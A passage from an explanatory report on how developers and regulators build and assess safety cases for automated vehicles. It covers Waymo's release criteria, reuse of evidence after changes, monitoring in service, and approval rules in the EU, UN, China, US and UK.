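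VV Methods divides the safety argument into claims about how the vehicle performs, claims about how the company developed it, and reasons for confidence in both. It also calls for developers to state possible counterarguments and refute them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) builds on this structure and adds arguments about the context and about the soundness of the methods. The VV Methods approach centres on a loop in which engineers estimate the risk, compare it with the accepted risk, add safety measures and estimate again.

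VVM's summary says that the approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove the safety" of an automated driving system. Later in the same document, the project says that engineers still need methods for combining the risks of many scenarios into a risk for the whole ODD. Without these methods, the loop works for only one scenario at a time, and the sum at the start of this section remains incomplete.

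### How developers decide

Developers have not settled on one structure for a safety case, and Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release. Aurora and Gatik, which develop self-driving trucks, have published outlines of their approaches. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an author from the British developer Wayve, uses Assurance 2.0, a method that extends the older practice of linking claims to evidence through explicit arguments.

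Waymo has published the most detail about its own decisions. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the structure of the company's safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release. The table shows six of them.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
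|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| High severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still appear |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, from real and simulated events, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
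| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service |

Of Waymo's assessments, the high severity assessment most resembles the coverage argument. Waymo checks the scenarios it can foresee and judges how many it has missed from the rate at which it discovers new ones. That rate is evidence about *U*. Predicted collision risk instead gives a rate per mile for the same vehicle. Impeded progress covers harm that neither would reveal, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

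Waymo's senior staff weigh the criteria together by judgement instead of adding these results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a full numerical total of the risks from such different sources "not currently achievable". The owners of each method write reports, a steering committee makes a recommendation and a safety board decides. This avoids false precision, but outsiders cannot repeat the judgement. The paper gives no pass marks. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but all the reviewers it describes work for Waymo.

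The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, release the new version to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A cap limits the harm if the estimate is wrong, although it does not make any kilometre safer. At the example's rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per km, the expected number of crashes over a cap of 10 million km is 0.06. If the true rate were 50 times higher, the expected number would be three, compared with 300 over a billion kilometres.

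A numerical total would still not be enough on its own, because an average can hide a high risk to a small group of people. Suppose 1% of the emerging pedestrians in the example use wheelchairs, and the vehicle is 20 times as likely to hit them. The total for the listed types rises by only about 6%. DGITM therefore recommends supplementing the weighted total with specific scenarios that the vehicle must handle safely, however rare they are. It suggests looking separately at vulnerable road users, people with reduced mobility and driving at night. Specific scenarios are also easier to explain to the public, for much the same reason that people trust a driving test.

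### What a change invalidates

A safety case applies to one version of the vehicle in one ODD. The sum shows which evidence a change affects.

| Change | Exposure | Crash probability in listed types | Unlisted types |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Mostly still valid, unless the car drives differently | Repeat the tests | Frequency still valid, but the response needs new evidence |
| New sensors or a new car | Mostly still valid | Validate the simulator again, then repeat the tests | Frequency still valid, but the response needs new evidence |
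| New city or wider ODD | Measure again | Repeat with the new traffic distributions | Record new driving |

Engineers can quickly rerun simulated tests after a software update, but hardware changes are harder to deal with. Betschinske and colleagues note that a sensor's resolution, its mounting position and vehicle vibration can all affect what the software detects, so old recordings may no longer match what the new hardware would record.

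VV Methods proposes that developers renew only the relevant evidence after each update, because renewing all of it would make the product uneconomic. But someone has to show which evidence is relevant, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. Engineers who alter only the code that handles cut-ins might not need to repeat the pedestrian tests, but if they retrain a single network that does all the driving, they have no good reason to assume that any of the old results still hold.

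DGITM lists the conditions to compare between a new route and the original approval: the number of junctions per kilometre, the speed of traffic through them, the other road users present and any obstructions to the view. If the new route is no worse in any of these respects, most of the analysis still applies. A manufacturer can prepare for this by basing its first analysis on the most demanding conditions it expects, but it must then meet a stricter standard than its first route requires.

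*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth after such a change. It extends the conservative Bayesian method described earlier to a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter encounters and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. The claim is that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.

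With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so it takes roughly eight winter scenarios to replace one summer scenario. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

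This case was favourable because the conditions became easier and the software stayed the same. A company moving from Phoenix to a Denver winter could not claim that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Their target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also far less demanding than the crash probabilities in the example above.

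### Feeding new types back

ISO 21448 includes monitoring vehicles in service to check whether the residual-risk estimate made at release was accurate. If the example vehicle's true rate is at most 6 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per km, the chance of any crash in its first 10 million km is at most about 6%. A single crash in that distance would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the estimate. Driving that far without a crash would show very little, so engineers also need to compare predicted and observed rates of more common events, such as hard braking.

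When a vehicle encounters something unexpected, analysts first look for a matching scenario type in the catalogue. If there is one, they update its exposure and parameter distributions, and check whether the simulator reproduces what happened. If there is none, they describe a new type, search old recordings for earlier cases, estimate its exposure and test the current software in it. The result may be a software change, a smaller ODD or, if the danger is serious, suspension of the service. Favarò and colleagues list partial and complete suspension among Waymo's options.

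A zero-event claim for a revised catalogue has to be based on kilometres driven after the revision. Suppose the fleet drives a second 10 million km and meets one unlisted type. The 95% limit on the frequency of unlisted types is then about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per km. If the engineers added the new type to the catalogue and counted all 20 million km as fitting it, they would get 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per km, but they would have changed the catalogue to suit the data.

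Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the event. Hard braking or a collision leaves a clear record, but if a vehicle passes too close to a cyclist it never detected, its log shows an uneventful trip. Op den Camp and de Gelder want monitoring to give an early warning when a vehicle responds differently from what engineers expected from its approval tests, and the EU project CERTAIN is developing methods for this until 2028. To find the near miss with the cyclist, however, the company would need a source other than the driving software's log, such as a complaint, a police report or a second program that examines the raw sensor data.

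## What approval rules require

In the EU, an authority must approve a driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and China is introducing a similar system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules also differ in how many scenarios they prescribe and how many they leave to the manufacturer.

| | Status in December 2026 | Scenarios | Check before release |
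|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | A minimum list, plus others that the manufacturer generates | The authority reviews the documents and runs or witnesses physical tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected to take effect in January 2027 | The manufacturer derives them from the ODD | The authority reviews the safety case and can order confirmatory tests |
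| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Requirements for specific scenarios | Company review, audit of the safety file and third-party tests |
| United States | Voluntary guidance under revision | None prescribed | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle |

### The EU regulation

The EU regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that drive between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to meet two targets. Compared with manually driven vehicles, the ADS must not increase the risk overall, and it must not increase the risk in any safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that halved the total crash rate but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would miss the second target.

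The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of crash data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour appears only in a footnote, as an indicative figure. The regulation sets no minimum number of test miles, and its tests are short compared with the distances in the RAND report. The lane-keeping test, for example, must last at least five minutes.

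Some of the listed scenarios have precise requirements. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If the pedestrian or cyclist is hidden, the vehicle need only slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could therefore meet this requirement and still hit someone at 30 km/h, although the manufacturer also has a general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions.

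The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's documents. It considers whether the safety argument is logical and whether the tests cover the chosen scenarios reasonably well. The regulation suggests minimum thresholds as one way to judge coverage, but gives no figures.

The authority must then carry out or witness physical tests in up to 13 groups, depending on the ODD. The manufacturer declares the limits of the system, and the authority chooses combinations of values within the scenarios, such as the vehicle's speed, the type of target and the curve of the lane. The cut-in tests must include:

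- avoidable and unavoidable collisions
- different sideways speeds
- other vehicles that brake or accelerate while cutting in
- cars, motorcycles and bicycles, where suitable dummies exist

Another test checks that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

Manufacturers can use simulation for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but the authority cannot base approval on simulation alone. The manufacturer must compare the simulator's results with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. The physical tests are too few to measure risk. For example, passing 20 randomly chosen cut-ins would show with 95% confidence only that a vehicle fails fewer than about 14% of such cut-ins. The tests are more useful for checking whether the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer's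 documents describe.

The manufacturer must also have a certified safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. After approval, the manufacturer must report a collision immediately if someone needs medical care, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. It has one month to report other problems that it needs to fix, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition. Once a year, it must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. The yearly figures are per hour or kilometre, so the authority can calculate rates as well as count events.

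### Valet parking without a limit on numbers

Since 2022, driverless vehicles have entered the EU market under a scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval but slows the collection of evidence. If 1,500 vehicles each drove for 12 hours a day, they would need about four and a half years to complete the 30 million hours of driving without a death that would support the indicative limit.

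The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting the limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The Commission's reasons are that systems are ready for large-scale production and that newer UN rules on steering and braking allow these cars to meet the requirements for ordinary approval. The amendment took effect on 24 March 2026 and adds requirements and test scenarios for parking.

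A parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or is in its path. This collision requirement is stricter than the cut-in formula, which accepts that some collisions are unavoidable. With the delays and braking assumed in that formula, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can come much closer to meeting the requirement by having the car drive slowly wherever someone could step out between parked vehicles.

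The amendment lists seven groups of tests. They include ordinary parking trips and tests in which testers cover a sensor, interrupt the wireless connection or place objects in the car's path that may be hard for its sensors to detect. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios from the ODD. A fixed list of tests is more convincing for parking than for city driving, because parking has a smaller ODD and the car can usually stop safely.

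A weakness of the list is that the manufacturer specifies the size of the object used in several tests. In these tests, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test positions include the far side of a bend and the top and bottom of a ramp. If the manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a standing child, the basic tests would not show whether the car stops for a crawling toddler, so the authority would have to ask for a test of that.

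### Two UN instruments

The UN rules come in two texts with matching technical requirements, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

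The UN's vehicle forum adopted both texts in June 2026. According to GRVA, twelve parties, including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. This fits the date GRVA's secretary gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

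The global regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and write a safety case. They must also test the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitor and report on the vehicles after release (GRVA). A late amendment requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GRVA).

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The statement is in the session report published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Orientation slides for the 20th ADS IWG and 17th GRVA ADS Workshop*.

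Under a strict test for cut-ins, the authority would stage one at a set relative speed and time to collision, and fail any vehicle that crashed. Under the UN approach, the manufacturer claims that its ADS handles the cut-ins in its ODD at least as well as a competent and careful driver. It supports the claim with tests and traffic data, and an assessor looks for gaps. The same rules can then apply to a motorway truck and a city robotaxi, which need very different tests. But two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority could also affect safety in other countries.

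### How an assessor tests the safety case

The assessor can use confirmatory tests to check selected claims. GRVA summarises an explanation of how to choose these tests, which the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The choice depends on the ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the system description and the manufacturer's claims. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If the ODD excludes snow, for example, the assessor could check that the vehicle will not start in snow. The assessor may run these tests in simulation if the tools are suitable, whereas the EU regulation requires physical tests.

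Draft guidance gives manufacturers considerable freedom in applying the human benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and would not presume that any one approach is better. The choice of approach can decide the result, because an ADS could match one of the two driver models in UN Regulation 157 and still crash where the other would not.

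The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives GRVA's timetable, which scheduled the document for the UN forum in November 2026 and allows for adoption in March 2027. For at least the first weeks, authorities would have only a draft to help them apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covers the structure of a safety case, confirmatory testing and templates for reporting incidents.

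In September 2026, the United Kingdom identified requirements in the regulation that had no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK asked whether to correct, simplify or remove the assessment section. Without a provision for a requirement, assessors must work out how to check it themselves, and they may choose different methods.

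The drafting group has begun a second phase of work, planned to run to 2028. It includes work on how to measure safety after release without waiting for crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on recordings of ordinary American driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs lists scores of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. The second score means that, judged by time to collision, a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time.

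These measures could signal a change in how a fleet drives, but they would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a threshold caught 80% of crashes and wrongly flagged 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 contained a crash, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for every crash caught. An authority could compare the rate of alarms before and after a software update, but it could not treat each alarm as a sign of danger.

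### China's national standard

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies, reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and excludes automatic parking. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The industry ministry will enforce it by approving each type of vehicle.

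The standard is based on the UN's global regulation and uses a similar benchmark, a competent and attentive human driver. It also requires a safety management system and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. However, it prescribes more than the UN text, including requirements for specific scenarios, separate provisions for Level 3 and Level 4, and test scenarios suited to Chinese traffic.

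Reviewers assess the company's ability to manage safety, auditors examine the safety file, and a third party runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. The third-party tests mean that approval does not rest only on the manufacturer's results. But like 20 cut-ins, these tests are too few to establish a very low crash rate, so the auditors still have to examine the manufacturer's larger body of evidence.

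### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate defects once the vehicles are in use. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026.

In January 2026, NHTSA gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft global regulation. It asked for supporting data and for views on whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. Now that the regulation exists, the agency expects each member country to begin the process of adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. The US vote in June therefore did not make the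 rules binding on American manufacturers.

NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it began collecting comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, behavioural competencies, remote assistance and testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and the agency plans to publish draft chapters separately before combining them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

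In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which it will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The UN rules could supply much of the technical assessment, and Gardner expects them to help bring automated vehicles to the UK (*UN automated driving regulation*, 2026).

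### Can a manufacturer prepare for the test?

A published list of scenarios gives developers an incentive to tune their software to the list. The EU's track tests include a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h. A developer could make the ADS very good at recognising that dummy at that speed without improving its response to a child who runs into the road at 10 km/h. The French transport ministry raised the same problem when it warned that manufacturers might treat an official list as proof of safety.

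The EU regulation provides some protection against this. The authority chooses the test values and can add scenarios, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is also safe in conditions nobody tested. An authority could strengthen this protection by keeping the values secret until the day of the test and varying the dummies' clothing and movements. But a few surprise tests will probably miss a rare weakness. If the ADS failed in 5% of the possible cut-ins, it would have a 60% chance of passing ten chosen at random.

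The UN approach makes tuning less attractive because manufacturers have no short list of tests to prepare for. However, the manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios in its safety case. If the assessor also draws the confirmatory tests from that safety case, nobody may test a scenario type that the manufacturer overlooked. The assessor can reduce this risk by listing scenarios from the ODD before reading the manufacturer's list.

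### How much the manufacturer decides

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports several parts of the UN draft, including the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after release. It mainly objects to how the United States might use them, warning that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. It wants NHTSA to evaluate the safety claims itself, require independent experts to do so or find another effective check.

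This objection is strongest in the United States, where no authority has to approve the vehicle. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority reviews the safety case and can refuse approval, but the assessor depends on the manufacturer for most of the evidence and needs enough expertise to question it. The public may see very little of that evidence. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps its confidential safety analysis and lets the authority inspect it, so outside researchers cannot check the authority's judgement.

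Consumer Reports also says that comparing an automated vehicle with a competent and careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It cites its December 2024 survey, in which 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test would be easier to understand than a safety case, and a vehicle that failed it would clearly need more work. A pass would show much less, because developers could prepare for the test and because seeing a pedestrian is only part of responding safely.

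Like the IIHS researchers, the organisation wants operators to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged. It also wants them to report whether the vehicle left its ODD and whether anyone assisted it remotely. Mileage figures would help check safety cases, since a manufacturer that predicted one injury crash per million miles would struggle to explain a rate of three.

Industry groups see the manufacturer's freedom as an advantage. According to GRVA, the carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the UN rules for combining high levels of safety with flexibility for innovation. Their argument is good where technology changes quickly, because a test written for one design may not suit the next. But flexibility also lowers manufacturers' costs, so the groups' support is not evidence that the assessment is strict enough. The motoring federation FIA is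 more cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA's advocacy director describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

Authorities will have to decide how far to rely on company procedures when manufacturers update their software. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate how manufacturers collect data, develop models and control changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal would require neither AI tests for individual products nor new approvals for model updates. Manufacturers could then fix problems quickly, but sound procedures do not show that a retrained model still brakes for a cyclist. An authority could allow updates without a new approval and still require the manufacturer to repeat the scenario tests for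 each version and submit the results.
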